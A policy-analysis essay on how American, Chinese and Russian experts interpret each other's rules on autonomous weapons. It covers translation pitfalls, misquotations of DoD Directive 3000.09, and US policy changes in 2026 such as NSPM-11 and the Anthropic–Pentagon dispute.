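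Chinese defence experts mostly write for each other. Bresnick argues that a paper written in Chinese for these readers is unlikely to misrepresent a technology deliberately, because colleagues would notice and foreigners are not the audience. Bresnick told Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that people in Washington often said China cares less than the United States about the risks of AI but could not give a satisfactory reason. Bresnick then spent about six months reading what Chinese experts had written and found that many of them worried about untrustworthy systems.

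Even candid authors may lack information. Bresnick warns that civilians may know little about secret programmes, and that PLA authors may be unaware of the newest work or barred from discussing it. Because criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated recommendations as veiled criticism. If an author urged China to build better sensors, Bresnick counted that as evidence that its sensors are weak. This is reasonable, but every military wants better sensors, so the method probably finds some weaknesses that the authors did not mean to report.

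Working-level authors are also less reliable about the United States than about their own side. CSET found that the Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles. The Chinese experts often cited China's gap with the United States as a reason to spend more on research, so an engineer who needs funding has a motive to exaggerate it. Their articles are therefore good evidence of what worries the PLA's specialists, but weaker evidence of whether American restraint is real.

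Purchasing documents provide a check on all this writing, because a military has to tell suppliers what to build. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls the PLA's published requests to industry "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities, including for space, cyber and psychological operations. Wuthnow recommends comparing what China says with what it builds and does. Satellite photographs of construction on the Spratly Islands, for example, contradicted Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarise them. A pledge about autonomy is harder to check, because a purchase request for a drone that can recognise targets may not show whether a person must approve the shot.

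### What censors and translators leave out

The supply of public Chinese sources is shrinking. Morris describes rules from February 2025 that ban publishing undisclosed information online about weapons tests, drills, deployments and the structure of military units. The PLA had already stopped outsiders from reading its air force and navy newspapers, and *China Military Science*, one of its two most authoritative journals, no longer appears to be publicly available. If fewer Chinese articles about American policy appear after 2025, officers may have lost interest or may only have moved the discussion out of public view.

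Another limit is that people who write about military AI tend to be enthusiasts for it, as Zeng notes in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of the few exceptions, warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Officers who think AI is overrated may write about something else, and a survey of articles on AI would miss them.

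English-speaking readers see only what someone has chosen to translate. During the Cold War the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, part of the CIA, translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and speeches, and university libraries could subscribe. According to Morris, the CIA ended the public version in 2013 and closed most remaining outside access in 2016. Commercial translators have little reason to cover obscure PLA journals, so the public now relies on translations by researchers with particular questions and funders. Someone who read only CNA's newsletter on Russian AI could easily overestimate how much Russian officers think about American AI.

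Machine translation has made Chinese texts much easier to read, but Morris argues that readers still have to judge who wrote them and whether they contain doctrine or speculation. Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies* quotes the analyst Peter Mattis making a similar point, that Chinese military publications are not always accurate or current and that their importance depends on the author and the author's post. That information can be scarce. Erickson's *China's Army in 2025* describes a large collection of reports on China's army that contains very little about officers' ranks.

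Analysts who lack good sources may assume that a rival thinks as their own side does, which is called mirror-imaging. Morris has watched Americans who played China in war games propose attacks on Japanese or Philippine civilians and even pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Morris reads Chinese doctrine as describing a more calculated and defensive approach to escalation.

### Evidence that goes in circles

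Two countries' experts may appear to confirm each other when one has only quoted the other. CSET examined public PLA contracts from April to November 2020 and classed about 1.9% of them as related to AI or autonomy. From such records it estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment, and stressed that this was a minimum. In 2022 Glukhov reported the same figure in Russia's main military journal, attributed it to "American scientists", and concluded that a new round of the arms race had begun. That September the figure appeared in English again in CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia*.

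The number in CNA's translation is almost certainly the American estimate, made in Washington from Chinese records, though an American reader might take it for independent confirmation by a Russian colonel. Glukhov's conclusion calls for the same caution. It shows that a Russian officer believed in an arms race, but he based that belief partly on American research.

Ideas circulate in the same way. Zeng quotes a 2020 Chinese article that lists the Third Offset Strategy, an American research plan, a Pentagon roadmap for uncrewed systems and the concept of "bee swarms". Other authors borrow from such lists. If an American analyst later cites Chinese interest in swarms as proof of a Chinese plan, some of the evidence may be American plans translated into Chinese. An outdated Pentagon projection can also alarm Chinese engineers, and Washington can then take their alarm as evidence that China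 is racing.

Readers can avoid circular citation by tracing each number or concept to the person who first published it. This is easier with budgets than with beliefs about restraint, for which the RUDN University study, for example, gave no source.

### How Americans misreport their own directive

Wuthnow thought Chinese observers could judge American intentions far more precisely than Americans could judge China's, because they can read US strategy papers, budgets and political debates. On autonomous weapons, however, the public material available to them has also included repeated errors by American officers.

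Colonel Pelini, the counter-drone official who said in February 2021 that policy required "a human within the decision cycle", misstated the rule, and others did too. Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and thought this was well within current policy. The news site Breaking Defense, reporting his remarks, called the requirement official policy.

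In 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that Colonel Pelini was "simply wrong" and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the 2012 directive. Allen found the mistake especially striking because Pelini worked on defence against drones. The directive let supervised weapons defend bases and vehicles automatically without senior review, so Pelini believed the policy forbade something it had expressly made easier.

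When the Pentagon reissued the directive, Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) correctly reported that it still did not forbid such weapons. The site's archive therefore contains both the error and the correct account. In May 2025 Horowitz, whose Pentagon office had rewritten the directive, published an article rebutting the persistent myths that it bans autonomous weapons, requires a human in the loop, and restricts research and prototypes. He added that a senior Air Force official had once promised "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has consistently opposed.

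Part of the confusion is understandable. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy, promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A foreign reader could mistake an accurate quotation of that promise for a rule about drones.

The misquotation has also affected how Americans see Russia. Livermore, in *Balancing Effectiveness and Ethics in Future Autonomous Weapons*, cited the directive as proof that humans will always make the final decision to use lethal force, and contrasted this with a Russia eager to leave such decisions to machines. This misstates American policy. Bendett also disputes the claim about Russia, and has described the Russian defence ministry's statements as close to the American approach.

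A Chinese or Russian analyst who trusts Pelini and Murray will believe that a person must approve each American attack. The analyst may then learn about the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend its ships. Its crew can switch it to an automatic mode when missiles arrive faster than people can respond. This is consistent with the directive, but the analyst would probably conclude that the Navy was breaking its own government's rule. Another analyst, who checks the directive and finds no such rule, may decide that the officers were lying to make their country look restrained, when they were only confused about the policy.

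The officers' version was wrong about the rule but roughly right about how cautiously the Pentagon was behaving. Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had even tried to take a weapon through the senior review. According to Horowitz, the myths had become real barriers because staff feared bureaucratic constraints that did not exist. However, caution based on a misunderstanding can end when someone explains the rules, and Horowitz wanted to explain them so that the armed forces could field autonomous weapons faster. To a foreigner who had believed Pelini, the 2025 article could easily look like a change of policy.

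Americans can also make their programmes sound more autonomous than they are. In 2020 Mike White, who oversaw the Pentagon's hypersonic missile work, said that AI and autonomy would help future missiles "optimize flight characteristics". He was talking about steering, which does not affect whether the directive counts a weapon as autonomous. Allen warned that a foreign government could misunderstand such remarks, especially about missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

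### Words that change in translation

The US standard is human "judgment", a word Washington deliberately chose over "control". Horowitz explains judgment as an informed human decision before force is used. The Pentagon thinks "control" suggests supervision during the attack, which many existing guided weapons do not allow. Chinese has separate words for the two ideas, 判断 (judgment) and 控制 (control), so a translator can preserve the difference. Zhu and Su lost it when they wrote that the US-led group of states accepted "meaningful human control" (有意义的人类控制).

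Russian creates a different problem, because English "control" can correspond to either of two words. Управление means steering or commanding something, while контроль usually means checking or overseeing it. An English speaker may understand a promise of "human control" in the sense of управление, with a person directing the weapon. If the drafters meant контроль, oversight from a distance would be enough. This could partly explain why Russia's list of methods of human control includes supervision of the factory that makes the parts. Including the factory looks evasive in English but is closer to the everyday sense of контроль, as in quality control.

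Russian authors also translate "in the loop" in different ways. Glukhov uses a phrase that CNA translates as "man-in-the-control-system", and accurately explains that only the operator decides to destroy the target. The RUDN University study uses the ordinary Russian expression for being kept informed. A Russian officer who read both could reasonably think they described different American policies.

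Chinese distinguishes 自动 (automatic), for a machine that runs by itself, from 自主 (autonomous), for one that makes its own choices. The official Chinese name for lethal autonomous weapon systems uses 自主. A Chinese reader who considers weapons that follow fixed rules only 自动 may overlook some that the Pentagon classes as autonomous, as may a Russian officer who uses Burenok's distinction. An American who reads in translation that machines will "automatically" kill cannot tell which word the Chinese original uses.

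Chinese officials also use 自主 in an unrelated sense, for things their country makes without foreign help. Exovera translates 自主研发 as "self-developed", and a weapon that a Chinese company describes this way may be steered by remote control throughout its flight. An analyst relying on a keyword search or a careless translation could mistake a boast about domestic manufacturing for evidence of autonomous weapons.

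智能化, usually translated as "intelligentized" or "intelligentization", is broader still. Bresnick describes it as the use of AI and other advanced technology for defence, and notes that the PLA has issued no official guidance on it and keeps its definition "purposefully vague". It can cover maintenance schedules, intelligence analysis and navigation as well as targeting, so an officer who calls for more 智能化 may not be calling for weapons that choose their own targets.

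CNA's translation of Glukhov uses "intellectualization" for a property of machines that, in Glukhov's account, separates AI from automation. This is narrower than the similar Chinese term, which refers to a stage in the modernisation of an entire military. Russian manufacturers use "AI" more loosely than Glukhov does. According to CSIS, they routinely apply it to automated systems that involve no machine learning, so their advertisements may call older technology AI.

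### One loitering munition under three texts

The three governments' rules differ even when they are translated accurately. Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that searches a marked area for 30 minutes and destroys any radar that matches its stored list of three enemy types. The crew chooses the list, the area and the launch time, but not the individual radar, and can recall the munition by radio until it strikes. Israel's Harpy works similarly, with a library of radar signals, and can search for up to nine hours.

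The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) explicitly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The munition is autonomous because it attacks a type of radar rather than a particular target that an operator has selected. The recall button does not change this, because the US definition includes weapons that an operator can override. Supervised weapons skip the senior reviews only when they defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, so the Pentagon would need to approve the munition twice for offensive use or waive the reviews. The 30-minute limit and marked area would help it pass, because the directive requires a weapon to finish within the time and area that its commander intended. A commander who understood the munition and set those limits could satisfy the requirement for human judgment.

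China's proposed treaty defines an "unacceptable" weapon by five features. The munition has only one of them, lethality, so it falls outside the ban. It also meets China's main condition for an "acceptable" weapon, because a person can suspend it at any time.

Russia's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes ordnance and anything that involves an operator. The usual Russian name for a loitering munition, барражирующий боеприпас, contains the ordinary word for ammunition. The Russian original of the definition probably uses the same word, in which case it excludes the munition almost by name. The recall link would probably exclude it too, because it keeps an operator involved. Russia would then judge the munition under existing humanitarian law and hold the official who ordered the launch responsible for the result. Russia's list of ways to exercise human control includes the limits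 on targets, area and time, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Autonomous weapon | "Acceptable" autonomous weapon | Probably ordnance, not an autonomous weapon |
| Why the army may use it | Senior officials approved it, and a commander judged its use appropriate | A person can suspend it at any time | Existing law allows it, and a named official is responsible |
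| Importance of the 30-minute limit | Helps meet a requirement | Not among the five features | One possible method of control |
| If the enemy jams the recall link | Still allowed, if reviewers accepted that risk | No longer "acceptable", but not in the proposed ban | Probably still allowed |

The texts differ most clearly when jamming cuts the munition's radio link. Horowitz describes a future American air-to-air missile that nobody could override after launch, and argues that it would still involve human judgment because a commander authorised the attack and an operator fired the weapon. The same reasoning would cover the jammed munition. China's condition requires that a person be able to stop the weapon during its flight, so a search that ends automatically after 30 minutes would not meet it.

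These differences can produce accusations in which neither side is lying. If Russia used this munition, an American analyst could accurately report that Russia had fielded an autonomous weapon, and a Russian diplomat could deny it by Russia's own definition. If the United States used it, the Pentagon would call it autonomous, while a Russian officer might consider it an ordinary munition and not understand why it needed two reviews. A Chinese munition that kept attacking after losing its link would breach China's stated condition, but a foreign observer would first have to establish that the link had failed and that the weapon had not been ordered to continue.

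## Whether readings change when policy and conduct change

If Chinese and Russian readers give weight to American limits, their writing should change when those limits change. Since 2023 the US government has reissued DoD Directive 3000.09, ordered a second rewrite, broken with an AI company over autonomous weapons and announced a military command for drones. Chinese officials and scholars reacted mainly to how American forces used AI in war and said little about the directive. None of the Chinese or Russian authors discussed here publicly expressed trust in the American limits and later withdrew it.

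### 2023: a reissued directive and thousands of drones

Western readers disagreed about the January 2023 reissue of the Pentagon's directive. Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed. It wrote that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons, but it thought the policies inadequate to the risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to make it easier to bring such weapons into the arsenal.

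In China, Zhu and Su treated the reissue as part of an American campaign to build a "responsible AI" image. Takagi's survey of that year's theory articles in the PLA Daily mentions no comment on the reissue.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the directive in January, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. A Chinese planner would have wanted to know whether the drones could attack without human approval and whether they had passed the directive's senior reviews. But in September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Foreign readers therefore could not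 tell whether the published rule had slowed the programme.

In a section of its defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress later asked to be notified of waivers under the directive. The section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The section tightened oversight slightly, and none of the Chinese or Russian writers discussed here mentions it.

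### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025. He told them to make the armed forces "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One project in the strategy, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses.

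In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment, but the memo's text does not support this. Hegseth never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and he cancels no named policy. In a primer dated late March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the directive as US policy. In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would make no sense if the memo had already abolished the directive's central requirement.

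Human Rights Watch still had grounds for concern. Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive "non-statutory requirements", and listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. The directive's senior reviews are non-statutory because they rest on a Pentagon order, not an act of Congress. The directive allows only the Deputy Secretary to waive them, and the memo does not specify which rule prevails. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is responsible for setting up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon before development.

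The fullest Chinese discussion of the strategy is by Zhang Aoran, in *Drawing the Line*, which Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published in June 2026. Zhang describes the memo's projects as an attempt to bring Silicon Valley's rapid iteration into the military. Zhang's reading is more accurate than the American campaign group's because it does not claim that the Pentagon has dropped human judgment.

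### The break with Anthropic and the "Terminator" statement

The new contract wording soon caused a public dispute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). OpenAI quickly signed an agreement that accepted "any lawful use". By May the Pentagon had deals with eight companies to run AI on classified networks.

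Anthropic had asked for a stricter rule than the Pentagon's own. The Pentagon's directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the senior reviews, so the Pentagon could reject the company's terms without changing its policy. A supplier's limits may have little effect even when they are written into an agreement. Zhang cites press reports that Google's agreement includes advice against using its models in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

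The dispute broke out days before the United States went to war with Iran, and China's defence ministry responded to both on 11 March. A reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the United States demanding "unrestricted" military use of AI and using AI against Venezuela and Iran. Neither the reporter nor Jiang used the word "lawful". In the bilingual text from China's Ministry of National Defense (2026), Jiang said that such choices, including "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", eroded ethical restraints and could lead to loss of control. He warned that the dystopia of the American film *The Terminator*, in which machines fight humanity, could one day come true.

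In the ministry's English version, Jiang Bin said that people must lead in military uses of AI and that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version of the same post includes only the first half, that people must lead (由人主导). The ministry may have left out the weapons clause for brevity, because Beijing has published the full formula many times. But China Daily opened its English report with that clause.

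Jiang Bin did not accuse Washington of breaking Directive 3000.09 or any other promise, and much of the statement concerned matters the directive does not regulate. American forces in Iran used Maven, a system that helps people find and rank targets, to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to an official whom Zhang cites. A targeting aid that leaves the decision to people is not an autonomous weapon. Commanders may rely on Maven too heavily, but that would not show that the Pentagon has abandoned its policy on autonomous weapons.

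The March 2026 statement repeated China's earlier position almost word for word. In its 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already called for human control of weapons and opposed the pursuit of absolute military advantage. It did both again in 2025, before the American changes. The 2026 statement mainly added the film and the American examples.

A week before the *Terminator* remark, Chinese diplomats had answered a similar report about cyber operations. In that report, a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking cited China's "lack of guardrails" to justify plans for AI tools that would search Chinese power grids for weaknesses. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States had "long been the leading source of instability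 in cyberspace", which is a long-standing complaint rather than a recent loss of trust.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who is not the ministry's spokesman, was more specific. Jiang (2026) argued in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that large language models are too unpredictable and unstable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that an American push to build them into military systems could set off a global arms race. Jiang wanted governments to agree on international red lines as soon as possible. Jiang's view is close to Anthropic's own position and to what PLA writers have said for years about unreliable AI.

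Russian media mostly relayed what others had said. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, carried the Chinese statement, according to Kim, in *Beijing called for stronger international regulation of artificial intelligence*. In June, Life.ru (2026), a news site that receives money from Russia's digital ministry, summarised a Bloomberg report on revised American targeting doctrine. According to the headline, the Pentagon would entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars, but the summary described only a more important role for AI. Because the item came from a general news site and concerned targeting doctrine rather than Directive 3000.09, it is not evidence of how Russian officers judge American restraint.

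### The ordered rewrite that has not appeared

American officials were already calling the directive outdated before the White House acted. In May Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. The administration wanted to raise the budget of one Pentagon group working on autonomous warfare from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, agreed at the hearing that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, new threats and lessons from Iran.

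The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required the Pentagon to review it every year after that. It called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and kept commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It did not use the phrase "human judgment". It defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could do without approving any attack.

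NSPM-11 also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions on nuclear use. The public text of NSPM-11 does not restore that ban, though a classified annex may do so and other US policy may still contain it. Chinese scholars had particular reason to notice this change, because they have shown more interest in the joint nuclear pledge that Xi and Biden made in 2024 than in the directive.

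The administration justified its haste partly by its view of its rivals. NSPM-11 accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gives no example. It also orders US intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including any "governance and policies" that threaten the United States. American officials could therefore treat a Chinese rule on human control as a possible threat to assess rather than a sign of shared concern.

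Critics feared that the rewrite would weaken the rules. The privacy group EPIC expressed this view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in weapons the Pentagon had fielded hastily, and that allies might then restrict American bases or overflights.

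An update could also widen the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring tools such as Maven under the directive. Just Security argued in July that the existing definitions needed to be updated, not replaced.

By 5 December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a new version. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and kept it private. Keeping it private would itself be a change, because the Pentagon published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. Until a text appears, nobody outside the government can establish whether the rewrite keeps the requirement for human judgment.

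The order had little effect on Chinese public writing. Neither Qi's article of the same month nor Zhang's analysis, dated five days after the signing, mentions it. On 18 July, China's Science and Technology Daily published *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, an English commentary by Liang Yilian and Hu Dingkun (2026), in answer to a Republican congressman who had called China the "supervillain" of AI. They accuse Washington of militarising AI, citing reports that an American model helped to strike about 2,000 targets in 96 hours. They do not mention the order either, although a presidential instruction to rewrite the American policy on autonomous weapons would have supported their argument.

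### Congress and the new command

While the White House was ordering the rewrite, a Senate committee tried to put the existing standard into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a report for the Arms Control Association, describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Systems would also need:

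- supervision by human operators, and a way to intervene or stop an attack;
- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The bill would also write the senior reviews into statute. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. The committee proposed a repository for failures and near misses, and assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these weapons in realistic conditions. In the same budget cycle, the administration proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

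The bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Zhu Rongsheng had complained of the same gap in 2021.

The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, though it would extend the directive to mission planning. A Hudson Institute analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). When the committees finished, it was uncertain whether either set of rules would become law.

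On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service will create its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability (described in Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials expect Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the laws the command needs. The mission statement covers building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, but not who must approve their attacks.

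The command is compatible with the Senate's rules, since the same committee had recommended a robotics command of its own. The Chinese and Russian writing discussed here mentions neither the bill nor the command. Military journals often take months to respond, so the omission of the command means little yet. The omission of the bill means more, because Liang and Hu wrote five weeks after the committee approved it and mentioned only news that reflected badly on Washington.

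### The case that the core rule survived

Defenders of the 2026 changes argue that Washington sped up its use of AI without abandoning human responsibility. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises responsible use and clear lines of accountability. Trump ordered the directive updated rather than repealed. Republicans on the Senate committee accepted a Democratic text that repeats the directive's central phrase.

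Horowitz, who served under Biden, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not especially worried about the Trump administration updating the policy. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because they have to fight with them, which is similar to Bendett's reasoning about Russian officers. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

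The Pentagon's own reassurance was weaker. A defence official defended American restraint by telling NOTUS that, under the directive, a person has "always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such requirement, as Horowitz had pointed out a year earlier, and claiming that it does is the Pentagon's most common mistake about its own rule.

On the public evidence, the defenders are right that the written standard did not change between January 2023 and June 2026, but they are less convincing about how much it constrains the military. In that period, Hegseth gave a new board broad power to waive requirements, and the administration asked for far more money for autonomous warfare. A reader in Beijing who compared only the texts would miss the large acceleration visible in budgets and organisations. Most Chinese military authors already followed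 programmes more closely than rules.

### Lost trust, confirmed suspicion or propaganda

Human Rights Watch lost trust in the Pentagon when it believed that the Pentagon's limits had changed. In 2023 it credited the Pentagon with serious, though inadequate, policies. In 2026 it wrote that the break with Anthropic was a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and it named a requirement that it believed had been dropped, though it was wrong about the memo.

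China's ministries published no comparable reversal. They had not credited American restraint before 2026, and they used the same principles to criticise Washington afterwards. This is equally consistent with sincere distrust of the Pentagon that events confirmed and with propaganda meant to embarrass it.

Among the Chinese cases, Zhang's analysis comes closest to reacting to the rules themselves. Zhang counts Directive 3000.09 among the existing American safeguards, but warns that its phrase "appropriate levels" leaves much room for interpretation, a weakness that Zhu and Su had passed over in 2023. The phrase dates from 2012, so the rule had not become vaguer. Zhang worries that a rule for weapons does not fit generative AI, which can shape a list of targets without being a weapon. Zhang takes part of the evidence from Ernst's and Michael's remarks at the Senate hearing, so the Chinese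 doubts partly repeat American ones. Zhang also declines to attribute the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to AI because the public evidence is insufficient, a caution that would be unlikely in propaganda.

The tone of Chinese comment followed relations between the two governments more closely than it followed American policy. The ministry's harshest language came in March, during the war with Iran. Qi's praise came in June, after the presidents had agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI, even though the January memo, the break with Anthropic and the war had already taken place. Liang and Hu's attack came in July, in response to an American insult. Three texts by different people for different readers cannot establish a pattern, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese trust changes with the directive.

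| Explanation | What it predicts | What the public record shows | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Authors who credited US limits withdraw the credit and name the change | Human Rights Watch did so; no Chinese or Russian author discussed here did | New articles by Qi or Zhang once the updated directive appears |
| Confirmed suspicion | The same judgement before and after, with new examples | China's foreign ministry on US conduct in cyberspace | PLA textbooks or studies from before 2026 that already assumed US weapons would attack without approval |
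| Propaganda | Loud criticism of damaging news and silence about stricter rules | The *Terminator* statement; Liang and Hu | Internal Chinese assessments that are calmer than the public ones |

None of the 2026 Chinese texts discussed here argues that China should loosen its limits on autonomous weapons because the United States has loosened its own. Zhang wants detailed records of how AI contributes to each strike, Jiang Tianjiao wants red lines, and the defence ministry wants people to lead. A short search also found no 2026 PLA Daily article that makes the argument. If PLA planners were making it, that would matter more than any press statement. It might appear only in internal papers, because public writers would find it awkward to make while the ministry was condemning Washington for the same conduct.

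Americans make the equivalent argument openly. NSPM-11 alleges that rivals disregard human oversight and also complains that bureaucracy had slowed the United States. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any discussion of the rules must include "what the adversaries are doing".

Chinese purchasing documents could show a change in how the PLA reads US policy that does not appear in published articles. If the PLA had concluded that American drones would soon attack without human approval, it might ask suppliers for weapons that keep fighting after they lose their radio link. Such requests would still be ambiguous, because the PLA could want these weapons to counter jamming, whatever the Pentagon's policy is.

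The updated directive should allow a clearer test. If the Pentagon drops the requirement for human judgment and Chinese specialists who once cited it stop giving the US credit in response, that would show they had given the rule some weight. If the Pentagon keeps or strengthens the requirement and official Chinese criticism continues unchanged, that would show the criticism does not depend on the directive's text.

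## How misreading could lead to hasty deployment or escalation

Misjudging a rival's limits on autonomous weapons does harm when someone acts on the mistake, by changing a weapons schedule or choosing a response to an incident at sea. A government that doubts a rival's sincere restraint has a reason to cut short the testing of its own weapons and field them early. If it trusts in restraint that doesn't exist, it will be unprepared for what the rival's weapons can do. In a crisis, that misplaced trust can also lead officers to mistake a machine's action for an ordered attack, or an ordered attack for a malfunction.

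### From disbelief to shorter testing

Suppose Pentagon planners decide that China's promise of human control is false, and that Chinese drones will attack without waiting for an operator. They will expect American drones to lose if a person must approve each attack, so they will want autonomous ones sooner. They can shorten a weapon's trials more easily than they can speed up its invention. When Chinese planners see weakly tested American weapons arrive, they conclude that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was a pretense. China then has a reason to abandon its restraint, even if that restraint was sincere.

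AI weapons may fail in conditions their designers did not foresee, and a military that skips realistic trials may first discover these failures in combat. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of such weapons, along with unexpected escalation and the erosion of human oversight.

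Parts of this sequence are visible in Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points to Hegseth's call for AI adoption at "wartime speed" and warns that Congress is moving more slowly. The administration has also accused rivals of disregarding human oversight and proposed deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. But none of the American documents discussed here gives disbelief in a rival's pledge as the reason for dropping a test, and the administration might want faster weapons even if it trusted Beijing completely.

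### Jervis on fear and on misplaced trust

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that want peace can end up arming against each other. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, so its neighbours had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

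Jervis thought the security dilemma was worse when leaders did not understand it. Leaders who believe that everyone knows their weapons are defensive will conclude that only an aggressor could object to them. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

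Officials who think their own country's weapons policy is plainly restrained can misread the other side's objections to it. An American official who believes Directive 3000.09 restrains the Pentagon may dismiss Chinese complaints as propaganda, while a Chinese official who believes Beijing's calls for human control restrain China's military may see American doubts as a pretext for an arms build-up.

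Jervis also described the opposite danger, that a government alert to other countries' fears may mistake an aggressor for a nervous defender. British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War. Jervis judged that their policy "helped destroy Europe", though it would have suited a Germany content with the status quo.

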